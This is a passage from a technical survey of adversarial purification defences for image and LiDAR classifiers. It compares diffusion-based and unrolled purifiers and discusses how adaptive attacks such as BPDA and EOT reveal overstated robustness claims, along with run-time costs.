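Adding noise only does harm here, because the two allowed distances are known exactly and the attack is too small to move the reading past their midpoint. With the Gaussian prior of standard deviation 0.1 m, however, too little noise leaves most of the perturbation in place. DiffPure leaves 80% of it on average at $\sigma=0.05$ m and 20% at $\sigma=0.2$ m, but it also shrinks genuine departures from the average by the same factor. Nie and colleagues describe this trade-off for images, where the noise has to be strong enough to cover the perturbation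 but weak enough to preserve what identifies the class.

A theorem supports the claim that adding noise hides an adversarial perturbation. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the distributions of clean and attacked images after noising to time $t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how different two distributions are, falls steadily as $t$ grows. But the proof doesn't depend on $q$ being a distribution of attacked images. If $p$ described cats and $q$ described dogs, their divergence would fall too, so noising hides the class as well as the perturbation, and the theorem doesn't show which disappears first.

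Noise at the chosen level doesn't hide the perturbation completely, either. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8 levels has a length of 443 levels. At $t^*=0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of only 43 levels in any one direction, so someone who knew the clean image and the direction of the attack could still detect the perturbation easily. The reverse process has to remove what remains of the perturbation by treating it as implausible, which depends on how well the network has learned its prior.

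Another theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one:

$$\|x-x_{\text{clean}}\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C+\gamma\,C_s .$$

Here $\gamma$ is half the integral of $\beta$ up to $t^*$, $C$ depends on the number of pixels, and $C_s$ limits the size of the score. The bound supports keeping $t^*$ small, but it is smallest at $t^*=0$, when there is no purification. It is also loose, because with pixel values between −1 and 1 the CIFAR-10 perturbation has length at most 3.5, while the middle term alone is at least 26.7 at $t^*=0.1$.

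Defenders therefore have to choose $t^*$ by experiment. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best time depended on the attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose the best time for it. The best time was about 0.075 for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, 0.1 for a max-norm budget of 8/255 and 0.15 for an attack that warps the image. (Their discussion swaps the first two values, but their main tests use the times given here.)

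*Guidance* relaxes this trade-off by bringing $y$ back into the reverse process. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), Wang and colleagues introduced it so that a purifier could use more noise and still return an image similar to the input. Bayes' rule shows where it belongs:

$$\nabla_v\log p(v\mid y)=\nabla_v\log p(v)+\nabla_v\log p(y\mid v).$$

The diffusion network supplies the first term, and the second is the gradient of a data term. With a squared distance, every step also moves the sample towards a suitably noised copy of $y$. This restores detail but also some of the perturbation, as the data step in half-quadratic splitting does, so guidance introduces a weight that the designer must tune.

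### ScoreOpt: gradient descent on a diffusion prior

A purifier can also use the diffusion network as a regulariser and run an ordinary optimiser. Zhang, Luo and Zhang do this in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, whose purifier is called ScoreOpt. Since a diffusion model doesn't provide $-\log p(x)$ directly, they use a form of its training loss instead, evaluated at the one image they want to purify:

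$$R(x)=\mathbb E_{t,w}\big\|D(x+\sigma_tw;\,t)-x\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $D$ is the diffusion model's denoiser, and the average is taken over noise levels $\sigma_t$ and noise samples $w$. An image scores well if the denoiser can recover it after moderate noise. ScoreOpt mostly uses low noise levels, because high ones would erase local structure.

Zhang, Luo and Zhang tried three objectives. The first is $R(x)$ alone, starting from $x=y$. The second adds a squared distance, $\lambda\|x-y\|_2^2$, with the weight on the data term. The third compares denoised images instead:

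$$R(x)+\mathbb E_{t,w,w'}\big\|D(x+\sigma_tw;\,t)-D(y+\sigma_tw';\,t)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Without a data term, the image drifted towards the peaks of the prior, and after enough steps both clean and robust accuracy fell sharply. The squared distance preserved clean accuracy but lost much of the robustness, and the result depended heavily on $\lambda$. With the third objective, both accuracies stabilised, and robust accuracy stayed near its best.

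The earlier model of a denoiser that passes a fraction $j$ of any small change helps explain these results. If $x$ retains a fraction $p$ of a change that is present in $y$, the three objectives, up to constants, are

$$(1-j)^2p^2,\qquad (1-j)^2p^2+\lambda(p-1)^2,\qquad (1-j)^2p^2+j^2(p-1)^2 .$$

The first objective has its minimum at $p=0$ for every $j$ below 1, so real detail eventually disappears too. For a perturbation that the denoiser mostly removes, with $j=0.2$, the squared distance with $\lambda=1$ keeps 61% and the third objective keeps 6%. For detail that the denoiser mostly preserves, with $j=0.9$, both keep 99%. Comparing denoised images therefore keeps the result close to $y$ only where the denoiser preserves the content of $y$. If an attacker finds a perturbation that passes through the denoiser, the third objective preserves it as it would real detail.

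ScoreOpt has two update rules. ScoreOpt-O draws a random noise level at each step and moves $x$ down the gradient. ScoreOpt-N adds noise to $x$, adjusts the noisy image over several gradient steps, and then denoises it once. ScoreOpt-N therefore returns the denoiser's output, much like returning $z$ instead of $x$ in half-quadratic splitting.

### PurSAMERE: a deterministic search in a ball

PurSAMERE, the purifier of Hoang and colleagues, uses almost the same reconstruction error, but divides it by the noise variance. Its $\ell_2$ ball around $y$ is an explicit data term. For small noise, the error in an image of $n$ values is approximately

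$$R(x)\approx n+\sigma^2\|s(x)\|_2^2+2\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x),$$

where $s$ is the score of clean data and $\operatorname{tr}\nabla s$ is the sum of its slopes along each coordinate. The middle term is smallest where the score is zero, which happens at the peaks of the density but also in the valleys between them. The last term tells these apart, because it is negative at a peak and positive at the bottom of a valley.

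Suppose the pole and the wall each give a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The score is zero at their midpoint, 19.85 m, so a purifier that only follows the score would stay there. The two terms multiplying $\sigma^2$ sum to $+250$ at the midpoint but about $-180$ at the wall, so minimising $R$ leads away from the midpoint.

PurSAMERE takes one step at each of 232 noise levels, from 50 down to 0.01, for pixel values between 0 and 1. At each level, it

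1. estimates the gradient of $R$ from four draws of noise and moves a distance of 1.5 uphill, to approximate the worst point nearby;
2. computes the gradient at that point, and uses it to move the original estimate downhill;
3. projects the result back into the ball around $y$, whose radius is between 2 and 3 in the experiments.

Hoang and colleagues use the same random seeds to generate the noise for every input, so an image always gives the same result. They chose this design because randomness can make a purifier look stronger than it is. They also train the classifier on a mixture of original and purified images, so their tests measure the purifier and the adapted classifier together, whereas DiffPure and ScoreOpt work with an ordinary classifier.

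### TARO: several noise levels in one target

A denoiser set for weak noise preserves detail but may keep the perturbation, while one set for strong noise removes more of both. TARO, the purifier of Wesego and Rooshenas, combines the two. At every step it adds noise to the current image at a low and a high level, denoises both copies, and forms the target

$$x_{\text{target}}=D_{\text{high}}+\gamma\,(D_{\text{low}}-D_{\text{high}}).$$

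Here $\gamma$ is a chosen guidance strength. The optimiser then moves the image part of the way towards the target, which it holds fixed during the step.

The target lies between the two denoised images when $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and beyond the low-noise one when $\gamma$ is greater than 1. For the LiDAR pixel at 19.90 m, the ideal denoiser returns 19.945 m at $\sigma=0.1$ m and 19.878 m at $\sigma=0.2$ m. The target is 19.98 m with $\gamma=1.5$, nearer to the wall than either denoised value, and 20.08 m with $\gamma=3$, which is behind the wall. TARO's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was also highest at $\gamma=1.5$ among the values Wesego and Rooshenas tried, and its robustness to max-norm attacks fell sharply at $\gamma=3$.

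For exact denoisers, and leaving aside the added noise, Tweedie's formula gives the regulariser whose gradient TARO follows:

$$R(x)=-\gamma\,\sigma_{\text{low}}^2\log p_{\text{low}}(x)+(\gamma-1)\,\sigma_{\text{high}}^2\log p_{\text{high}}(x).$$

The densities are those of clean images blurred at the two noise levels. When $\gamma$ exceeds 1, the second term penalises images that look plausible only after heavy blurring. However, the formula is then no longer guaranteed to define a proper probability density, so it can be read as a prior only loosely. The basic version of TARO adds no data term to this formula.

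### A diffusion denoiser in half-quadratic splitting

*Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Deep Denoiser Prior* (2020), which introduced DPIR, chooses its denoiser's strength to match the noise variance $\lambda/b$ that the $z$-step of half-quadratic splitting assumes. A diffusion network can take over this step because it already denoises at many strengths. Setting $\sigma^2=\lambda/b$ and writing $s_\sigma$ for the score at that noise level gives

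$$z=D(x;\sigma)=x+\frac{\lambda}{b}\,s_\sigma(x).$$

Substituting this into the plug-and-play fixed-point equation, $(x-y)+b(x-z)=0$, cancels $b$ and leaves

$$(x-y)-\lambda\,s_\sigma(x)=0 .$$

This is the condition for a stationary point of $\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2-\lambda\log p_\sigma(x)$. A diffusion denoiser in the $z$-step therefore gives the original objective, with the negative log density of slightly blurred images as the regulariser.

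The designer can also raise $b$ each round, so the denoiser starts strong and weakens. For the pixel at 19.90 m, with $\lambda=0.04$ and $z=y$ at the start, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | $b$ | $\sigma$ | $x$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 m | 19.900 m | 19.878 m |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 m | 19.882 m | 19.917 m |
| 3 | 16 | 0.05 m | 19.916 m | 20.000 m |

The first round moves the estimate slightly the wrong way because strong noise blurs the two surfaces together. The later rounds correct this, and $z$ ends at the wall, which is the MAP estimate, without any randomness.

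The error in $x$ still isn't the Gaussian noise that the network is trained to remove. DiffPIR, a restoration method from *Denoising Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Image Restoration* (2023), deals with this by adding noise again after each data step and lowering the noise level each round. With an identity operator, DiffPIR would be a form of DiffPure guided by the weighted average of $y$ and $z$.

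### What separates the families

The purifiers differ in these parts:

| Purifier | Prior | Explicit data term | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | PixelCNN | Max-norm limit | Greedy search |
| Defense-GAN | GAN generator | Squared distance | Gradient descent on the code |
| DiffPure | Diffusion model | None | Random sampling |
| ScoreOpt, prior only | Diffusion model | None | Gradient descent |
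| ScoreOpt, third objective | Diffusion model | Distance between denoised images | Gradient descent |
| PurSAMERE | Score network | $\ell_2$ limit | Projected gradient descent |
| TARO, basic version | Diffusion model, several noise levels | None | Gradient descent |
| DU-AP | Small denoiser | Squared distance | Five trained stages |

These purifiers all look for a plausible input near the received one. They differ mainly in the size of the prior, in whether they sample or optimise, and in whether training sets the solver's parameters. A designer can make these choices separately, for example by putting a diffusion denoiser into DU-AP's $z$-step or by training a few ScoreOpt steps as the layers of a network.

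The main exception to this common form is that some methods lack a data term. In ScoreOpt's experiments, changing only the data term had a large effect on both clean and robust accuracy. If a diffusion purifier outperforms an unrolled one, its larger prior may therefore be only part of the reason.

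## Testing against an attacker who knows the purifier

A useless purifier can look effective when tested with an attack that ignores it. Suppose again that clean inputs have two equal pixels, and that the classifier labels an input positive if its first pixel is above zero. The clean input is $(0.2,\,0.2)$, the purifier replaces both pixels with their average, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$.

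Without a purifier, the attacker lowers the first pixel and succeeds once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.2. With the purifier, the same attack lowers the average by only $\epsilon/2$, so it needs $\epsilon$ above 0.4. An attacker who knows about the averaging lowers both pixels and still succeeds once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.2, so the purifier has added no robustness. If the input had ten pixels and the purifier averaged them all, the first attack would need $\epsilon$ above 2, while the informed attack would still need it only above 0.2.

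### The purifier's share of the gradient

The informed attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the received input. By the chain rule, this is the classifier's gradient at the purified input, multiplied by the transpose of the purifier's Jacobian $J_P$:

$$\nabla_y L\big(f(P(y)),t\big)=J_P(y)^{\top}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x),t\big)\Big|_{x=P(y)} .$$

In the two-pixel example every entry of $J_P$ is a half, so the gradient spreads equally over both pixels.

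Some purifiers have no usable Jacobian, for example because they round pixel values. *Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) is the standard way to attack them. The attacker runs the real purifier in the forward pass, then uses the Jacobian of a similar, differentiable function in the backward pass. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which Athalye and colleagues used to attack the total-variation defence.

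The identity approximation fails in the two-pixel example, however, because the classifier's gradient involves only the first pixel. The attack again lowers only that pixel and needs a budget above 0.4. A purifier can therefore withstand identity BPDA and still fail against the exact gradient.

PurSAMERE, the deterministic purifier that searches a ball around the received image, shows how much even this rough approximation can reveal. Hoang and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD and a max-norm budget of 8/255, once through the classifier alone and once with identity BPDA. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

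| Search radius | Clean | Attack on classifier alone | Identity BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

Testing with an attack on the classifier alone overstates robust accuracy by 15 to 40 points. A designer who ran only that test would wrongly choose the smallest radius, which scores best in the first two columns and worst in the last.

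In a longer test, with 200 BPDA steps on 1,000 images, the version with radius 3 kept 67.9% accuracy. It kept 63.9% against an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 and 66.9% against a budget of 12 in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute changes. The extra steps made little difference in the max-norm test, which suggests that the attack had nearly converged, although more steps can't correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

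### Averaging over randomness

A diffusion purifier draws fresh noise every time it runs, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. An attack that follows one draw may find a perturbation that works only for that draw. *Expectation over transformation* (EOT) averages the gradient over $M$ independent runs:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_y L\big(f(P_m(y)),t\big),$$

where $P_m$ is the purifier with its $m$-th set of random numbers. The random part of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$, so 20 runs reduce it to about 22% of its size with a single run. EOT can be combined with exact gradients or with BPDA.

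This makes the tests slow. An attack of 200 steps with 20 draws per step runs the purifier 4,000 times per image, so many evaluations use only a few dozen or a few hundred images.

Randomness also complicates the accuracy score. If a system labels an attacked image correctly in 90% of runs, a single trial will usually count the image as safe. But an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Which accuracy to report therefore depends on whether the application allows repeated submissions.

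A stricter test gives the attacker the purifier's random numbers, which makes the purifier deterministic and removes the need for averaging. Hoang and colleagues cite results by Yiming Liu and co-authors (2025), who attacked DiffPure this way using BPDA. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8% with the usual random sampler and 4.98% with DDIM, a sampler that adds no noise during the reverse process. After Liu's group fine-tuned the diffusion model for robustness, the DDIM version reached 39.16%.

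These figures probably understate how well DiffPure would do in practice, because an operator can keep the random numbers secret. But they suggest that more of its protection comes from unpredictability than from an ability to recognise and remove perturbations. PurSAMERE's 69.08% is much better under comparable rules, though its classifier had the advantage of training on purified images.

Like any particular attack, the known-randomness test gives only an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack. Hoang and colleagues describe it as giving a reliable lower bound, which can be true in comparison with tests that hide the random numbers.

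### Shortcuts through inner loops

Purifiers that optimise the image at test time introduce another source of error. Suppose the purifier takes $T$ gradient steps on a regulariser, starting from $x_0=y$:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\eta\,\nabla R(x_i).$$

The Jacobian of one step is $I-\eta\nabla^2R(x_i)$, where $\nabla^2R$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The exact attack multiplies the Jacobians of all $T$ steps. If the attack code treats each $\nabla R(x_i)$ as a constant, the second derivatives disappear and every factor becomes the identity. For plain gradient descent, this error makes the attack equivalent to identity BPDA.

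Omitting these factors can have a large effect. If one direction has $\eta\nabla^2R=0.5$ and another has 0.1, five steps leave 3% of a change in the first and 59% in the second. An attack with constant gradients is computed as if both changes survived completely, so it may use much of its budget on changes that the purifier removes.

Wesego and Rooshenas point out that this mistake is easy to make in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. By default, its gradient function doesn't keep the information needed to differentiate the gradient itself. The purifier still works normally, so the tester gets no sign that the attack is incomplete. More EOT draws don't help, because every draw is missing the same information.

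Wesego and Rooshenas illustrate the problem with CLIPure, a purifier that Mingkun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It cleans an image with an inner optimisation loop that uses either CLIP, a network that matches images with text, or a diffusion model. The published robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack with a max-norm budget of 8/255, were 91.1% for the CLIP version and 88.0% for the diffusion version. Both fell to 0% when Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing derivatives.

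The team that ran this test had designed a competing purifier, so a retest by a team without one would be useful. But the mathematical reason for the error is clear, and its size shows that a high score means little if the attack can't account for the purification.

This also weakens the evidence for PurSAMERE. Its purification consists of 232 optimisation steps, and Hoang and colleagues replaced the derivative of the whole loop with the identity, explaining that clipping and iterative optimisation make the exact derivative hard to compute. An attack with exact derivatives could reduce the 69.08% considerably.

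In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce and colleagues tested a range of test-time defences with attacks suited to each. None significantly improved on static defences, and some made the underlying network less robust.

### DiffPure under five attacks

Researchers have probably tested DiffPure against more kinds of attack than any other purifier. The first, second and last rows below come from Wesego and Rooshenas, and the others from Hoang and colleagues. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

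| Attack | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT, 50 steps and 15 draws | 89.02 | 81.40 |
| PGD with EOT | 91.41 | 51.25 |
| BPDA with EOT, 200 steps and 20 draws | 92.5 | 42.2 |
| BPDA with known random numbers, 20 steps | 85.94 | 16.8 |
| DiffBreak, low-frequency | – | 0.0 |

The attacks in the first four rows have a max-norm budget of 8/255. The clean accuracies in these rows differ, so the tests didn't all use the same version of DiffPure, and the last row uses a newer diffusion model. The differences between rows therefore aren't due only to the attacks. In the first row, DiffPure looks far stronger than adversarial training, which reached about 65% in the PGD comparison by Wesego and Rooshenas, but by the second row DiffPure is behind.

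Kassis, Hengartner and Yu published the DiffBreak attack at NeurIPS 2025. Most attacks add fine, noise-like patterns that a diffusion model can easily detect as unnatural. The low-frequency version of DiffBreak changes the image smoothly over larger areas, so the result stays statistically closer to real photographs. It limits the change with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing the features a neural network extracts from them.

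In the last row, single pixels may change by more than 8/255, so the 0% is not a result for that budget. It does reveal a weakness in the prior, because a smooth change can remain plausible even after the noise has covered the fine detail.

Exact attacks on diffusion purifiers are becoming more practical as the models need fewer steps. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes a purifier that uses 29 steps on ImageNet, few enough to pass the full gradient back through every step. They report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack with a max-norm budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and call it a new record. But they suggest that their method works partly because added noise misdirects attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, a better gradient estimate could lower the accuracy.

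### TARO and AAOpt

Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO against a broader range of attacks than most purifier designers use. They also designed AAOpt, the purifier with a learned model of adversarial perturbations, so the two strongest methods in their comparison are their own. TARO-2 uses two noise levels, and TARO-2-AA adds AAOpt's perturbation model.

| Purifier | BPDA-EOT | PGD-EOT | AutoAttack-EOT, full gradient | DiffBreak |
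|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.40 | 51.25 | – | 0.0 |
| ScoreOpt-O | 81.36 | 64.96 | 74.22 | – |
| ScoreOpt-N | 90.07 | 65.62 | – | – |
| AAOpt | 91.36 | 85.12 | 85.54 | 85.41 |
| TARO-2 | 88.90 | 88.27 | 71.09 | – |
| TARO-2-AA | 92.49 | 86.91 | 87.50 | 90.10 |

The PGD attacks on AAOpt and TARO took 20 steps with 20 draws each, and used a one-step approximation of the gradient. AutoAttack used the full purification sequence, but on only 128 images.

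TARO-2 loses 17 points between those two tests. With 128 images, chance could easily move its score by 8 points in either direction, but it can't explain a loss of 17. The attack and the gradient both changed, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The 71.09% score is a better guide than 88.27% to how TARO-2 would do against an informed attacker.

An earlier check by Wesego and Rooshenas did not reveal this weakness. An attack that treats TARO's denoised target as fixed does not account for how the denoiser responds to a change in the image. When they removed this restriction, TARO-2's accuracy under PGD fell only from 88.27% to 86.51%. But the attack still used the one-step approximation, so the result doesn't rule out problems in the rest of the sequence. The purifier's own loss also treats the target as fixed, so removing the restriction changes the purifier as well as the attack.

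ScoreOpt-O instead rises from 64.96% to 74.22%, even though the second attack should be stronger. Chance would not usually produce a gap this large with 128 images, so the two tests probably had different settings. The ScoreOpt figures in the PGD column may come from earlier publications, since they have no error ranges and AAOpt is the only competitor that Wesego and Rooshenas say they reimplemented for direct comparison.

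If so, TARO-2's lead of 23 points over ScoreOpt-O under PGD means little. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, Wesego and Rooshenas give error ranges for both methods, which suggests they ran both themselves. TARO-2 led by only about 3 points there (72.3% to 69.5%). In the AutoAttack test on CIFAR-10, ScoreOpt-O was ahead by four images out of 128.

AAOpt and TARO-2-AA are much more robust, with nearly the same accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. They differ by only two or three images under AutoAttack, which is too few to show which is better. The DiffBreak test is even smaller, with 64 images and three trials.

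Wesego and Rooshenas also created low-frequency attacks against DiffPure and applied them to their own purifiers. AAOpt kept 93.2% accuracy and TARO-2-AA kept 94.7%, compared with 85.4% and 90.1% under direct attack. Direct attacks should do more damage than transferred ones, so this suggests that the direct attacks' gradients contain useful information. A harder test for both purifiers would reward the attacker both for causing wrong labels and for finding perturbations that the perturbation model doesn't recognise.

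### Unrolled networks under attack

Unrolled networks are easier to attack with exact gradients, because they have few stages and training already requires gradients through all of them. Most of the research on their robustness concerns image reconstruction, where the attacker tries to degrade the reconstructed image rather than cause a wrong label.

Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, studied ADMM-DAD, an unrolled ADMM solver that reconstructs an image from a quarter as many measurements as pixels. It learns a transform with $N$ rows that makes images sparse. Kouni attacked the network with a one-step gradient attack, both during training and afterwards, and bounded the difference between its average error on training and test data. With $K$ layers, $n_{\text{train}}$ training images and an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the bound grows roughly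 as

$$\sqrt{\frac{N K\log(1+\epsilon)}{n_{\text{train}}}} .$$

Earlier bounds for ordinary networks multiply together one factor per layer, so they can grow exponentially with depth. In this bound, the exponential growth is inside a logarithm, which reduces it to a factor of $\sqrt K$.

Training and test errors can be close together even when both are large, as in Kouni's results for ISTA-Net, another unrolled network. On CIFAR-10, as the attack budget rose from 0.01 to 1, the network's test error under attack rose from 0.023 to 0.229. The gap between its training and test errors fell from 0.0070 to 0.0015 because by then it did badly on both.

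ADMM-DAD was much more robust, with its error rising only from 0.020 to 0.034 over the same range. Larger transforms also reduced the error under attack, although the bound grows with $N$. The bound therefore poorly predicts which design is more robust.

The smallest budget, 0.01, allowed only a very weak attack, because the 256 measurements of each image already contained random noise with a typical $\ell_2$ length of 0.16, sixteen times the budget. The largest budget was about six times the length of the noise, so ADMM-DAD's modest increase in error there is more impressive. Ten-step PGD gave a similar pattern.

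These results show that an unrolled network can learn to resist attacks that use its own gradients. It's unclear whether DU-AP has learned to do this, because Gkillas and colleagues don't describe the attacks in its training set. A small reconstruction error is also weak evidence that a downstream network would give the right label.

Networks that haven't been trained against attacks can fail badly. Saberi and colleagues attacked MoDL, an MRI network with ten unrolled rounds of quadratic-penalty splitting, the same basic scheme as DU-AP. On 75 knee images, image quality under attack, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), was 16.16 dB. Their defence raised it to 34.69 dB, cutting the mean squared error by a factor of about 70. Four other unrolled MRI networks also produced visible errors under attack.

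The defence is a purifier with an inner optimisation loop. It reconstructs the scan, simulates a new scan that skips different frequencies, and reconstructs that too. It then adjusts the input within a small ball to reduce any disagreement between the second reconstruction and the original measurements.

Saberi and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack, which tries both to spoil the reconstruction and to keep this disagreement high. To compute its gradient, they unrolled a fixed number of the defence's steps. PSNR was:

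| Steps in the attack | No defence | Defence with as many steps | Defence run to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.23 | 29.47 | 34.34 |
| 25 | 19.32 | 32.79 | 34.16 |
| 50 | 19.96 | 33.39 | 34.14 |
| 100 | 21.02 | 33.78 | 34.01 |

The ten-step attack lowers quality by about 5 dB when the defence also stops after ten steps, but by only 0.35 dB when the defence runs to convergence, which takes about 119 steps on average. An effective attack therefore has to unroll an optimisation-based purifier for roughly as many steps as the purifier runs. A test that unrolls far fewer steps would miss much of the possible damage.

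Even the 100-step attack isn't the strongest possible, because it measures damage to the reconstruction before the defence corrects the input. A direct attack would maximise the error that remains after this correction.

It is unclear how much of this applies to purification, where there are no skipped frequencies for an attack to corrupt. The defence also relies on skipping different sets of frequencies, so it has no obvious counterpart for a complete range image. The general lesson about unrolling enough steps still applies.

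### Attacks that transfer between denoisers

Attacks can transfer between denoisers, which suggests that an attacker may not need the exact purifier. Ning and colleagues created perturbations for DnCNN that also damaged the output of DPIR and of DeamNet, an unrolled network.

For SwinIR, a transformer with a very different architecture, the average PSNR over 12 test images fell from 30.4 to 29.4 dB, and the largest drop was 2.3 dB. Attacks also transferred in both directions between two copies of DnCNN that Ning and colleagues had trained on different images, one on animals and the other on landscapes.

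The most damaging perturbations pointed in nearly the same direction as the Gaussian noise already in the image. This may make the transfer less surprising, since such a perturbation strengthens the noise, and most denoisers leave more noise behind when it is stronger than the level they are set for. A purifier's input usually has no added noise for a perturbation to strengthen. A drop of 1 dB also means only about 26% more squared error, which might not change the classifier's label.

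Their results are a good reason to be suspicious of a purifier whose security depends on secrecy, but they don't show how often an attack on one purifier-classifier pair would also fool another. To measure that, a tester could train a substitute purifier, attack it together with the real classifier, and pass the attacked inputs to the real system.

### The missing adaptive test of DU-AP

The published attack on DU-AP used gradients only from LENet, although DU-AP is particularly easy to test properly. Its five stages are differentiable almost everywhere, so an attack doesn't need BPDA. Dropout is normally off after training, which makes DU-AP deterministic, so an attack doesn't need EOT either.

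The gradient has a simple structure. Let $X_k$ be the derivative of the estimate after $k$ stages with respect to the received input $y$, and let $J_k$ be the denoiser's Jacobian at stage $k$. Leaving out the horizontal penalty and using the correct form of the data step,

$$X_{k+1}=\eta I+\big[(1-\eta-\eta b)I+\eta b\,J_k\big]X_k,\qquad X_0=I .$$

The term $\eta I$ appears because every stage reuses $y$, which gives the attacker a gradient path that bypasses the denoiser. With $b=1$ and $\eta=0.25$, about 52% of a change to $y$ still reaches $x$ after five stages, even if the denoiser's output does not change. The attacker is therefore unlikely to lack a useful gradient if DU-AP returns $x$, but if it returns $z$, the gradient has to pass through the last denoiser.

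The computation is modest too. With 64 channels at full resolution, the denoiser's intermediate results take up about a third of a gigabyte of memory for all five stages. A backward pass needs roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so 40 PGD steps would need about 4.4 trillion multiplications in the purifier per scan. A modern graphics processor can do that in about a second, not counting the time for LENet.

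A good test would use the same scans and budgets as the original test, and start some runs from the perturbations that worked best against LENet alone. The end-to-end attack should then do at least as much damage as those perturbations do after purification, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. The score should also fall close to zero as the budget becomes very large. Square Attack, which did more damage than PGD to the undefended LENet, would be a useful second check on the whole system.

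The competing defences should also be tested against attackers who know them, using gradients through ATOP's purifier for ATOP and the retrained network's own gradients for retraining. DU-AP led ATOP by at most 0.022 IoU in the original tests. When the attack took account of the purifier, PurSAMERE's accuracy fell by 15 to 40 points, depending only on the search radius. A change a small fraction of that size could put ATOP ahead of DU-AP.

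## What each kind of purifier costs and preserves

Gkillas and colleagues argue that DU-AP takes little compute to run because it is small, with about a hundredth of ATOP's parameters. Diffusion purifiers are larger than ATOP, with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. But purifiers also take time, alter clean inputs and need training data, and DU-AP has fewer published measurements of each than the generative purifiers.

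Some of those rivals are now quite fast. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) introduced OSCP, which runs a diffusion network only once per image. *LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) presents a purifier of the same name for mobile devices such as phones and drones. The table compares them with purifiers from earlier sections. A dash means the figure is missing from the papers compared here.

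| Purifier and data | Parameters | Network evaluations per image | Reported time | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DU-AP, LiDAR | 0.05M | 5 | – | – |
| ATOP, LiDAR | 5M | – | – | – |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 35.7M | 10 to 30 | about 2 s, Jetson Orin Nano | 3.4 points |
| LightPure, CIFAR-10 | 45.6M | 1 | 0.2 s, Jetson Orin Nano | about 4 points |
| TARO-2, CIFAR-10 | – | 40 (10 when timed) | 1.38 s per 128 images, A100 | 1.4 points |
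| DiffPure, ImageNet | – | about 150 | 11 s, server GPU | 4.8 points |
| OSCP, ImageNet | about 860M | 1 | 0.1 s, server GPU | 2.9 points |

The hardware and image sizes differ, so the times can be compared only between LightPure and DiffPure on CIFAR-10, and between OSCP and DiffPure on ImageNet. The figure for DiffPure's accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 comes from a separate test by Wesego and Rooshenas.

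### Parameter count and run time

Run time is roughly the number of network evaluations times the multiplications in each, divided by hardware speed. The parameter count predicts run time poorly because a convolution reuses its weights at every pixel. A 3 × 3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, whatever the image size. The layer performs 2.4 billion multiplications on a full 64 × 1,024 range image, but 151 million if earlier layers have shrunk the image to a quarter of its height and width.

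DU-AP's small denoiser needs about 37 billion multiplications per scan, apparently because it works at full resolution throughout, whereas many large networks do much of their work on shrunken images. A processor that sustained a trillion multiplications per second would take about 37 milliseconds. That would fit within the 100 milliseconds between LiDAR scans but leave less time for segmentation. Only a measurement on the vehicle's own computer can show whether DU-AP is fast enough.

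LightPure has 28% more parameters than the diffusion model in DiffPure, but Khalili and colleagues found it up to ten times faster on the same board. Changing only the sampler can make as much difference. *FMVP* (2026), a paper on video, reports that DiffPure took 35.91 seconds per video on an RTX 4090 graphics card with the standard DDPM sampler and 3.62 seconds with DDIM, which can skip most of the steps.

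A diffusion purifier's running time depends mostly on how many times it evaluates its network. Nguyen and colleagues timed their purifier, NADD, on ImageNet at 1.2 seconds for 10 diffusion steps and 24.7 seconds for 200, or about 0.12 seconds per step in both cases. In the OSCP comparison, DiffPure took 11 seconds for 150 steps, or about 0.07 seconds per step. OSCP is faster than DiffPure because it evaluates its network only once, though that evaluation takes 0.1 seconds, no less than one DiffPure step.

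Timing a purifier on batches can make it look faster than it would be on a vehicle. The 1.38 seconds for TARO-2 covers a batch of 128 images, or about 11 milliseconds each, but a car can't wait for 128 scans before it processes the first. Wesego and Rooshenas also timed only five optimisation steps, although their main CIFAR-10 tests used 20 steps and seem to have averaged 20 purification runs per image. If so, the tested defence takes about 0.9 seconds of A100 time per image, roughly 80 times the 11 milliseconds.

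### Purifying in one evaluation

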